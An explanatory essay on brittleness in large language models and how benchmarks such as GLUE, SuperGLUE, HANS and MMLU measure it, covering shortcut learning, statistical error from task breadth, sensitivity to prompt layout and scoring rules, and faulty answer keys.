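# Brittleness in large language models and the larger, more diverse benchmarks built to measure it

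## What brittleness means and what a benchmark measures

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Many current models also take images as input. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring answers, to measure what these models can do. Brittleness is failure caused by a change that should not matter, such as new wording, a close variant of the task or a repeated attempt.

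Brittleness is puzzling mainly because the best models are so strong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites recent AI achievements that include gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Yet several leading models miscount the coffee mugs in a picture from the paper's own test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains a broader set of such failures, with 17 visual tasks of five items each. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models on that test in mid-2026, solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%.

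A language model that can prove a hard theorem may still be unable to count mugs, whereas we can assume that a person who proves one can also count. This is much of the reason language models are difficult to test.

### How a test works

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. The tester turns it into a prompt, which is the full text the model receives. The prompt includes the instructions, the question, the layout and sometimes a few worked examples. Researchers call a prompt with such examples few-shot and one without them zero-shot. A scoring rule converts the model's response into a mark, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right.

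*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 LLM benchmarks and illustrates the parts of a benchmark with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. GSM8K is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model gives a short answer to each problem, which is marked correct only if it exactly matches the official one. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching for at least some items. When a correct answer can take many forms, testers sometimes have a second language model judge the response (17.1% of the benchmarks) or ask people to rate it (13.0%).

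These procedural choices affect the score. On a multiple-choice item, the scorer can read the letter that the model writes or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (Kaddour, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes benchmark results that changed significantly with this choice alone. Scores also vary by chance, because a model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a weighted list. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. However, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) reports that answers still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests, and therefore recommends several attempts at each item.

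Even a carefully produced score may measure something other than the intended ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A reasoning test that requires answers in a strict computer-readable format partly measures formatting skill, and 21.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had such a requirement. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

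Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test items or their answers, which can raise the model's score through recall. According to Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-3's developers learned after training that a bug had left some test material in the data, but they could not afford to retrain the model. An answer key error occurs when an item's official answer is wrong or the item has no single correct answer, so a good response can be marked wrong. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them.

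### Four forms of brittleness

A model is brittle to surface form when it fails under a perturbation, which is a change to the prompt that leaves the correct answer the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". The paper measures robustness by dividing accuracy on reworded prompts by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. This ratio can miss brittleness. If rewording makes a model fail ten items it had answered correctly and correctly answer ten it had failed, its accuracy doesn't change and it scores 1. Detecting these changes requires comparing results item by item.

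A model is brittle to near variants when it solves one item but fails another that needs the same skill, with different details and usually a different answer. For example, it might correctly add up the price of three pens and four notebooks, then fail when the shop sells scissors and glue at the same prices. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing model weaknesses, has separate categories for rephrasing a problem, swapping its variables, and reordering it or adding a distraction. Swapping variables generally produces a near variant, while the other changes are perturbations. This separation is useful because a near variant can also be harder than the original. Bean and colleagues point out that writers of a calculator-free mathematics exam choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it does not predict success with larger numbers. A lower score after such a change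 may reflect weak arithmetic, so the tester has to match the difficulty before calling it brittleness.

Brittleness to repetition needs no change to the prompt at all: the model answers correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. It is easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy figure. Take two agents, an agent being a model that acts through tools, for instance by issuing a refund. Both have an accuracy of 70%. Agent A completes the same seven tasks in ten every time and always fails the other three, whereas Agent B has a 70% chance on every task. Researchers separate such cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct. For one task with success probability p and independent attempts,

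pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Agent B solves about 99% of tasks at least once in four attempts (pass@4), but solves only about 24% on all four (pass^4). Agent A averages 70% on both measures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why the difference matters in practice. An operator can find the tasks that Agent A always fails and avoid assigning them to it, but cannot do this with Agent B.

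How capable an AI system appears can also depend on how reliably a tester requires it to succeed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses measurements by the research organisation METR, which found that the length of the tasks AI systems complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the same data, the tasks they complete 80% of the time are roughly four times shorter.

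Brittleness across tasks means that a model's abilities are uneven from one task to another. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on tasks that economists use to make people exert effort. Adding three small numbers was easy for the models and counting the zeros in a large grid was hard, although economists had traditionally regarded addition as more demanding. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern an "uneven capabilities surface", and Kelly and colleagues call it a "jagged frontier", a phrase that goes back to 2023 work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues.

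This form stretches the word brittleness somewhat, since counting zeros and adding numbers are different tasks. Moving from a task people find hard to one they find easy should not matter, but this expectation rests on human difficulty, which seems to be a poor guide to difficulty for models. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on statistical models for AI testing, gives results for 22 models on a set of graduate-level science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

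Higher accuracy does not automatically remove the other forms either. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks for agents and found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a measure that combines consistency across attempts, robustness to changed conditions and the match between a model's confidence and its success. Two benchmarks are limited evidence for a general trend, but they show that accuracy can improve without a similar improvement in reliability.

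### The statistical case for breadth

If a model's abilities are uneven, its score on one task is a poor estimate of its performance on others. Breadth, the number of kinds of task a benchmark covers, helps with this problem, and simple statistics can describe how.

Suppose a model's accuracy varies from task to task with a standard deviation σ of 20 percentage points. A tester who draws one task at random, and takes the model's accuracy on it as the average over all tasks, will typically be wrong by about 20 points. If the tester draws k tasks independently and averages the results, high and low values partly cancel. The variance of the average is σ²/k, so its typical error, which statisticians call the standard error, is

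σ/√k.

For 200 tasks, the standard error is 20/√200, or about 1.4 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 points either way. Because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, halving it takes four times as many tasks, in this case 800.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same reasoning to single questions. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen and much larger population, and divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, where n is the number of questions. It might seem to follow that a benchmark with enough questions needs no variety. It does not, because questions of the same kind are not independent evidence about performance on other kinds. With k tasks, m items in each, and a standard deviation s between item scores within a task, the error in the overall average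 is approximately

√(σ²/k + s²/(km)).

If each item is marked either 0 or 100, s is at most about 50 points. A test with 10,000 items from a single task has an error of √(400 + 0.25), which is still about 20 points. Spreading the same 10,000 items over 200 tasks, with 50 items in each, reduces the error to √(2 + 0.25), or 1.5 points.

The effect also occurs in real benchmarks, on a smaller scale. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Tripling the standard error means having about one-ninth as much information, so the 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones.

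A comparison between two models is more precise if both answer the same questions. Leading models tend to get the same questions wrong, and Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between their question scores on popular benchmarks. Subtracting one model's score from the other's therefore cancels much of the random variation that comes from which questions were chosen.

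The σ/√k argument holds only if the tasks are a fair sample of the uses that the tester cares about. Adding tasks reduces random error but not bias. If a collection leans towards tasks on which models score 10 points higher than usual, 200 of them give a precise estimate that is 10 points too high. Few benchmarks sample tasks in a way that would justify the formula. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling, including 7.0% that used no other method. Another 12.3% took their items solely from readily available datasets, and a further 27.0% did so in part. They conclude that a small, well-designed set can have higher construct validity than a large one, at lower cost.

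A deeper difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of uses to draw from. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its expected performance over a "task environment", a set of tasks together with the probability of meeting each one. They argue that generality is a sounder target for testing than intelligence, and they derive a mathematical guarantee that tightens by about √n when n tasks replace one. But somebody has to choose the probabilities. A hospital and a software company would choose differently, so the same model would have two different averages, both correct. NIST asks testers to state at least whether a score describes the questions in the benchmark or the wider population of similar questions, because two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider population.

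Even with a fair sample, an average does not show where failures lie. A model that scores 95% on 190 tasks and zero on the other ten averages just over 90%, about the same as a model that scores 90% on every task. Dhar and colleagues note that two models can have equal averages even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. NIST found a subtler difference between two groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. Models averaged roughly 83% on both. Performance varied more from one question to the next on the table questions than on the logic questions, but it varied less when a model answered the same question repeatedly.

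### Three ways to enlarge a test

A tester with a larger budget can add more kinds of task, more versions of each item or more attempts at each item. This choice determines which kinds of brittleness the test can detect.

A benchmark with more kinds of task can reveal that a model does well on some tasks and poorly on others, provided that the tester reports results for each task as well as the average. Collections such as HELM, which replaced single datasets, take this approach. Adding tasks cannot by itself detect the other forms of brittleness, because testing a model once on each item, in one wording, does not show how it would respond to a different wording or on a second attempt.

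Rewording each item can reveal brittleness to surface form, and changing its details and answer can reveal brittleness to near variants. These extra versions add little to the estimate of average ability across tasks, for the same reason that extra questions about one passage add little to DROP. Testing the model several times on each version also helps, because a single wrong answer after a rewording might be due to chance, and the tester could mistake inconsistency for sensitivity to wording.

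Testing each item several times can detect brittleness to repetition, but only if the tester looks at the spread of results. Averaging the attempts instead makes the accuracy figure more precise, though the gain shrinks quickly as attempts are added. In an example by Miller in which item difficulty is evenly spread, two attempts per item cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of items.

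Together, the three additions multiply the number of responses a benchmark requires. Two hundred tasks with 50 items each require 10,000 responses. Five wordings of every item raise the total to 50,000, and four attempts at each wording raise it to 200,000. Testers therefore have to choose among the additions, and for most of the period since 2018 they mainly chose more kinds of task.

Decisions about safety and deployment depend on what a benchmark measures, because a model can pass a broad test with one attempt per item and still fail when a user rephrases a request or a process runs a thousand times. Researchers at Princeton University suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to do the same work unsupervised.

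## GLUE, HANS and high scores from the wrong rule

In the mid-2010s, researchers usually built a language system for one task and tested it on one dataset. They tested a system for sorting film reviews on film reviews, for example, and learned little from its score about how it would handle other text. Most systems of the time struggled with text unlike their training data, so *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined results on nine existing English tasks into a single score, to reward models that carry knowledge of language from one task to another.

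GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) has nine tasks. In two of them, the model judges a single sentence, deciding whether it is grammatical or whether a film review is positive. In three, it compares the meanings of two sentences, such as two questions from the website Quora. The other four involve inference, which mostly means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each task has its own training examples, from 393,000 for the largest to 634 for the smallest. Some of these sets are deliberately small. A model can learn little from 634 examples, so a high overall score should require knowledge gained elsewhere. Entrants uploaded their answers to a website, which averaged the task scores with equal weight.

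### How quickly models passed the human baselines

The best average score was about 70 when GLUE appeared. Later in 2018, Google's BERT reached 80.5. Its developers trained it on a large body of text, partly by having it fill in missing words, and then trained it further on each task's examples, a step called fine-tuning.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured how well people do on GLUE. They showed crowdworkers 20 practice examples per task, had five workers label each of up to 500 test items, and took the majority answer. People averaged 87.1, against 83.9 for the best model as of 24 May 2019. By early July, little more than a year after GLUE's release, a model had reached 88.4.

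Nangia and Bowman made clear that their human score was a low estimate. Their workers learned each task from 20 examples, while BERT had 364,000 for the Quora task alone. Models beat people on that task by more than 12 points on one of its two measures, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched the official labels. On items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5. This selection favours people, but BERT also did somewhat better on these items than it did overall, so ambiguous items probably lowered both scores.

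The results were very different on WNLI, where the task is to work out which noun a pronoun refers to in sentences written to contain no simple statistical cues. People scored 95.9, while BERT scored 65.1, which a model can get by always giving the more common answer. The small training set of 634 examples may explain much of this failure, but a reader who looked only at the average score would have missed it.

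In May 2019, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues introduced *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor to GLUE. They invited proposals, received about 30, and looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve but current models could not. The final eight included GLUE's two hardest tasks and added questions about longer passages. A version of BERT with extra training averaged 71.5, and people averaged 89.8.

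That gap lasted about 19 months. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's model of that name scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and that several DeBERTa models combined had a score of 90.3 on 6 January 2021. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that a Google system had also passed the baseline.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. The single DeBERTa model beat the human figure on three of the eight tasks and trailed on five. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) calls the human figures unreliable and describes estimates based on 100 test items per task. An accuracy near 90% on 100 items has a standard error of 3 points. If all eight estimates were that rough, the human average would have a standard error of about 1 point,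 ten times the margin by which DeBERTa first passed it.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how researchers had come to treat the two benchmarks as markers of progress in language understanding generally, not only on the tasks they contained. Whether a high score showed such progress depended on how the models got their answers, and one group had already studied this for GLUE's largest task.

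### Three shortcuts in natural language inference

The task was natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". If the premise is that someone lives in Carrollton and the hypothesis is that they have a house there, the answer is neutral, because they might rent a flat.

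GLUE's largest NLI dataset is MNLI, whose premises come from ten kinds of sources, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test set, where random guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were getting some of these answers from rules that have little to do with meaning. They tested three such rules:

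- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- **Subsequence:** assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- **Constituent:** assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. This fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

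Each rule is a special case of the one before it. All three work well on MNLI. Its training set has 2,419 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and in 2,158 of them (89%) the premise entails the hypothesis. The other two rules are right about 95% of the time. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this pattern arose because crowdworkers who had to write a sentence that follows from another could save effort by reusing its words.

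Of the 261 pairs that break the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly by using a second shortcut that treats a missing "not" as a contradiction, while still applying the overlap rule to other pairs.

### How HANS separates the rule from the skill

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) in which the rules often fail. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template reads "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", with nouns such as "senator" and "lawyer" in the gaps. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 in total.

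The researchers also ruled out some other explanations for failure. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in the relevant grammatical patterns. Because the labels "contradiction" and "neutral" were often hard to tell apart for these sentences, they merged the two into "non-entailment", which made chance performance 50%.

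BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI in the usual way, produced these results:

| Shortcut tested | Accuracy when the premise entails the hypothesis | Accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The six figures average about 55%, close to the score from guessing, because BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. It was nearly perfect where the rules work and far below chance where they fail. On pairs that only swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, its accuracy was 0%.

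HANS was harder than MNLI for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, and three annotators trained in linguistics averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well whether the premise entailed the hypothesis (75%) or not (77%), so the three rules are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

Many HANS pairs are near variants of one another. For example, it takes the same knowledge of grammar to recognise that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer" as to recognise that it does not entail "The lawyer advised the actor".

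BERT's MNLI score probably didn't come entirely from these rules. Pairs with complete word overlap make up only 0.6% of the training set, so BERT must have handled most of the rest some other way, perhaps partly with looser versions of the same shortcut. HANS shows that on one kind of sentence pair, BERT's correct answers were poor evidence that it had used the grammar.

### Why the ordinary test missed the fault

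MNLI's test items came from the same process as its training items, so the shortcuts worked on them too. Only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs break the overlap rule. If the proportion is the same in MNLI's development set, which has 9,815 separate pairs that researchers use for testing, it should contain about six or seven of them. A model that got every one wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

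Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance.

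Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so the network had no way to learn from them which rule its designers wanted. More pictures of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities to learn the wrong rule, because the regularities behind them are often natural ones, such as cows tending to stand on grass.

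In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which picks the answer. Accuracy on the MNLI development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. A copy's MNLI score therefore gave almost no information about how it would handle the swaps.

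The same experiment complicates the original HANS result, because the 0% on swapped sentences came from one copy of BERT, and another copy could have done much better. The failure on the other two shortcuts was more consistent across copies. *UNMASK* (2026) found similar weaknesses in its own BERT models, which averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailment items for the three shortcuts.

### Whether the training data was to blame

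BERT's reliance on overlap can be blamed on its training data. If overlap nearly always means entailment in MNLI, a model that learns this pattern has done what it was trained to do. McCoy and colleagues largely accepted this explanation. Other research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in tests of grammar, so it probably had the information it needed, but MNLI rarely required it to use that information.

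They tested the idea by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of MNLI's size, to the training data. The new pairs used the same 30 templates but repeated no sentence pair from HANS. BERT's accuracy then rose to 100%, after rounding, in all six groups, and its score on the ordinary test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Another model still scored only 26% on the non-entailment overlap items because its design ignores word order. For BERT, changing the training data was enough to fix the measured fault.

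BERT might have learned the 30 templates rather than the grammar in general. McCoy and colleagues checked by leaving some templates out of the added data and testing on those. BERT went from 0% to 100% on swapped subjects and objects without having seen any in the added pairs. But it fell from 100% to 0% on passive sentences where the premise does entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still contained passives where the correct answer was non-entailment, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

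Min and colleagues added far fewer pairs, 1,215, which they made by swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment overlap items rose from 28% to 73%. Accuracy also rose on sentence types that the new pairs did not include, which supports the view that BERT already had much of the relevant grammar. Passives were again the exception, at 13%, and the researchers suggest that BERT's original training may not have taught it passives well. So the training data seems to explain much of the failure, though probably not all of it.

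This reply doesn't make MNLI a better test. Whether the fault lay in BERT or its training data, someone using BERT to compare sentences would get the same wrong answers and couldn't have foreseen them from its MNLI score. McCoy and colleagues could write the missing examples because they had already guessed the shortcut, so we can't infer anything from their result about shortcuts that nobody had guessed.

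Developers of later models mostly stopped reporting NLI results. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found only one release paper for a large language model that included them, GPT-3's. But the imbalance that HANS exposed had not disappeared. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that in one set-up Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, scored 98.9% on HANS items where the premise entails the hypothesis and 42.3% on those where it does not. The second score is much better than BERT's, but still below chance.

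### The two lessons drawn at the time

One lesson was to include more kinds of task. GLUE had started with this idea, and SuperGLUE added new formats and harder material. Variety makes it less likely that a single trick will work on every task. But nearly all of these tasks still came with training examples from the same source as their test items, so a model could learn a different shortcut for each task and still earn a high average score.

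The other lesson was to add tests aimed at a suspected fault. McCoy and colleagues concluded that researchers also need test items that deliberately depart from the training data. GLUE had included a small test of this sort from the start, with 1,100 handmade items labelled by the linguistic skill they require. In mid-2019, when the best model had already passed the human average on GLUE, models reached only 0.42 on this set, against 0.80 for people, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The result did not count towards the GLUE score. Such tests take few resources and are easy to interpret, but someone has to suspect the fault first, and each test covers only a narrow range of behaviour.

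The next widely used benchmark, MMLU, followed the first lesson and extended the range of a single test to 57 subjects.

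## MMLU and a single score for 57 subjects

By September 2020, language models had passed the human baseline on GLUE and almost reached it on SuperGLUE. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) argued in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that such tests missed most of what the models had learned. Developers were training models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, which included a lot about medicine, law and physics, but no benchmark tested this knowledge across many subjects. The paper introduced one that did, usually called MMLU.

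MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which range from elementary mathematics to ones that take years of study, such as professional law and virology. Every subject has at least 100 test questions. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

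Unlike GLUE's tasks, MMLU's subjects do not come with large training sets. The prompt contains at most five worked examples from the subject. Hendrycks and colleagues expected this to stop models from relying on misleading cues in a benchmark's own training data, as BERT did on MNLI. It does prevent that, but a model may still have seen the test questions during its general training, or have learned patterns common in exams, such as the correct option being the longest.

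The best version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when given five examples and about 37.7% with none. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They based this on the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile of each source exam (about 87% for medical licensing), and made an educated guess where they could find no such figure. The estimate therefore describes a hypothetical group with a top test-taker for each subject.

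GPT-3's average score hid large differences between subjects. The model scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could complete the standard rule for the order of arithmetic operations but gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

### One question, two layouts and several ways to score it

A tester has to decide how to lay out each MMLU question. These are two layouts of the same high-school mathematics question. The left column follows the program published with MMLU, and the right column follows an early 2023 version of a widely used testing program from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

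| Original program | EleutherAI program |
|---|---|
| The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school mathematics. | *(no opening line)* |
| How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? | Question: How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? |
| *(no heading)* | Choices: |
| A. 75 | A. 75 |
| B. 76 | B. 76 |
| C. 22 | C. 22 |
| D. 23 | D. 23 |
| Answer: | Answer: |

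A tester can score a model on MMLU by comparing the probabilities it gives the answer letters or by reading what it writes. The original MMLU program compares the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest as the model's answer. A model can therefore earn a mark even if it would have written something else. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates this with a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote".

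Scoring the written answer is closer to how people use a model, but it penalises a model that gives the right answer in a full sentence. Sometimes it is the only option. Mai and Liang used it in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* because many companies no longer let outsiders see their models' probabilities.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looked into these details after users of its public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, a model from Meta, scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard used the EleutherAI program, which at the time compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "B. 76", instead of single letters. Hugging Face ran the same models through three programs:

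| Model | Letter probabilities (original) | Written letter (HELM) | Whole-answer probabilities (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by about 8 points under the original program and lost to it by about 4 under EleutherAI's. The two letter-based methods differed by at most 2.4 points on each of the eight models, so most of the discrepancy came from the EleutherAI program. Its maintainers soon changed it to match the original.

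The three programs also laid out their prompts differently, so this comparison can't show how much the scoring rule alone mattered. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) kept the same style of prompt and changed only what the program scored. Mistral 7B got 58.6% when they scored the letters and 48.3% when they scored the text of the answers, while Falcon 7B rose from 25.4% to 29.1%. The 95% confidence intervals were only about 0.8 points either way, because MMLU has so many questions. These intervals account for chance in which questions are in the test, but not for the choice of scoring rule, which changed Mistral 7B's score by more than ten times that margin. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish their exact prompts and code, and not to copy scores from other papers.

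Developers could also choose how much help to give their own model. According to Mai and Liang, Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% when it wrote out its reasoning, and compared this with GPT-4's score from an ordinary prompt with five examples. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. The choice of method determined whether the model scored just above the 89.8% estimate for experts or well below it.

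Mai and Liang also retested 25 models with prompts that were as uniform as they could make them. For 18 of the models, the new score was within 2 points of the developer's figure. The other seven scored lower than their developers had reported, by as much as 5 points in the case of Claude 2.1. These lower scores don't prove that the developers inflated their figures, since a uniform prompt can put a model at a disadvantage. Claude 3, for example, answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to reply with a single letter.

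### How small changes reorder a leaderboard

Even with the scoring rule fixed, the score depends on formatting. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that accuracy changed by about 5% with edits as small as writing the options as [A] or (1) instead of (A), or adding a space before the answer.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, studied what such changes do to a ranking. They tested 11 openly available models, all from 2023, under more than 22 settings. They shuffled the options, replaced the letters with symbols, changed the scoring rule, edited the instructions and altered the worked examples. In one experiment they moved the correct answer to the same position in every question. Four of the models show the range of results:

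| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.4% | 30.8% | 69.4% | 50.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4% | 56.5% | 67.4% | 69.9% | 66.5% |
| Yi 34B | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |

Every model favoured some answer positions over others. When the correct answer was always at B, Llama 2 7B Chat rose from tenth place to second. Alzahrani and colleagues give this eight-place shift as their largest, but their full results include a larger one. When the correct answer was always at A, Llama 2 7B rose from last place to first, narrowly ahead of Yi 34B, because it chose A so often.

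These figures are better evidence of a bias in the models than of an error in published rankings, because no sensible tester would put every correct answer at A. Random shuffling is a fairer test, and the researchers tried it in three subjects after rewriting questions with options such as "all of the above". Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi 6B fell from third to ninth as its accuracy dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%, and Llama 2 13B Chat rose from ninth to fifth.

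Some of this movement could be chance. The three subjects together have about 300 questions, so the standard error is nearly 3 points, and only about 6 points separated third place from eighth. The top two models kept their places. But small gaps are normal on a leaderboard, and someone choosing between two models a point apart would be relying on a smaller difference than the layout can cause.

Removing the subject's name, ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", or using worked examples from unrelated subjects hardly altered the ranking. Replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols such as œ and § lowered every model's accuracy. A tester could not easily have predicted which changes would be harmless. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend showing the model all the options and then scoring the text of its answer, which reduced the bias towards particular letters. They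 acknowledge that this doesn't make rankings fully stable, and the same choice lowered Mistral 7B's score by ten points in the comparison by Biderman and colleagues.

### Questions with wrong answers or none

Some of MMLU's questions are faulty. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects, tracing them to their original sources where they could. The experts judged whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the official answer was that option.

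MMLU's questions contain many kinds of error. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which appears nowhere in it. In some chemistry questions, a line of the question appears as option A and the real option D is missing, probably because a program split the source text in the wrong place. In one logic question, two formulas differ only in their brackets and mean the same thing, but only one is marked correct. Questions on law and accounting often assume US rules without saying so.

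Gema and colleagues found faults in more than 9% of the questions they checked. After adjusting for their sampling, they estimated a rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark. The rate varied widely by subject. It was above 20% in college chemistry and logical fallacies, and it reached 57% in virology, including 33% of questions with the wrong official answer, 14% that were unclear and 4% with more than one correct answer. These rates depend partly on judgement. When three annotators checked the same questions, their agreement was nearly perfect in formal logic but more moderate in virology, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

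Faulty questions matter most when they change which model looks best, and Gema and colleagues report large changes of this kind. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to first once they removed the faulty questions, but the original rank comes from a long public leaderboard and the new one from a group of only ten models. Within those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 questions remained, so the gap between the best and worst of the ten models (93% and 86%) amounts to three questions. The corrected scores are much stronger evidence that these models knew virology than that any of them knew it better than the others.

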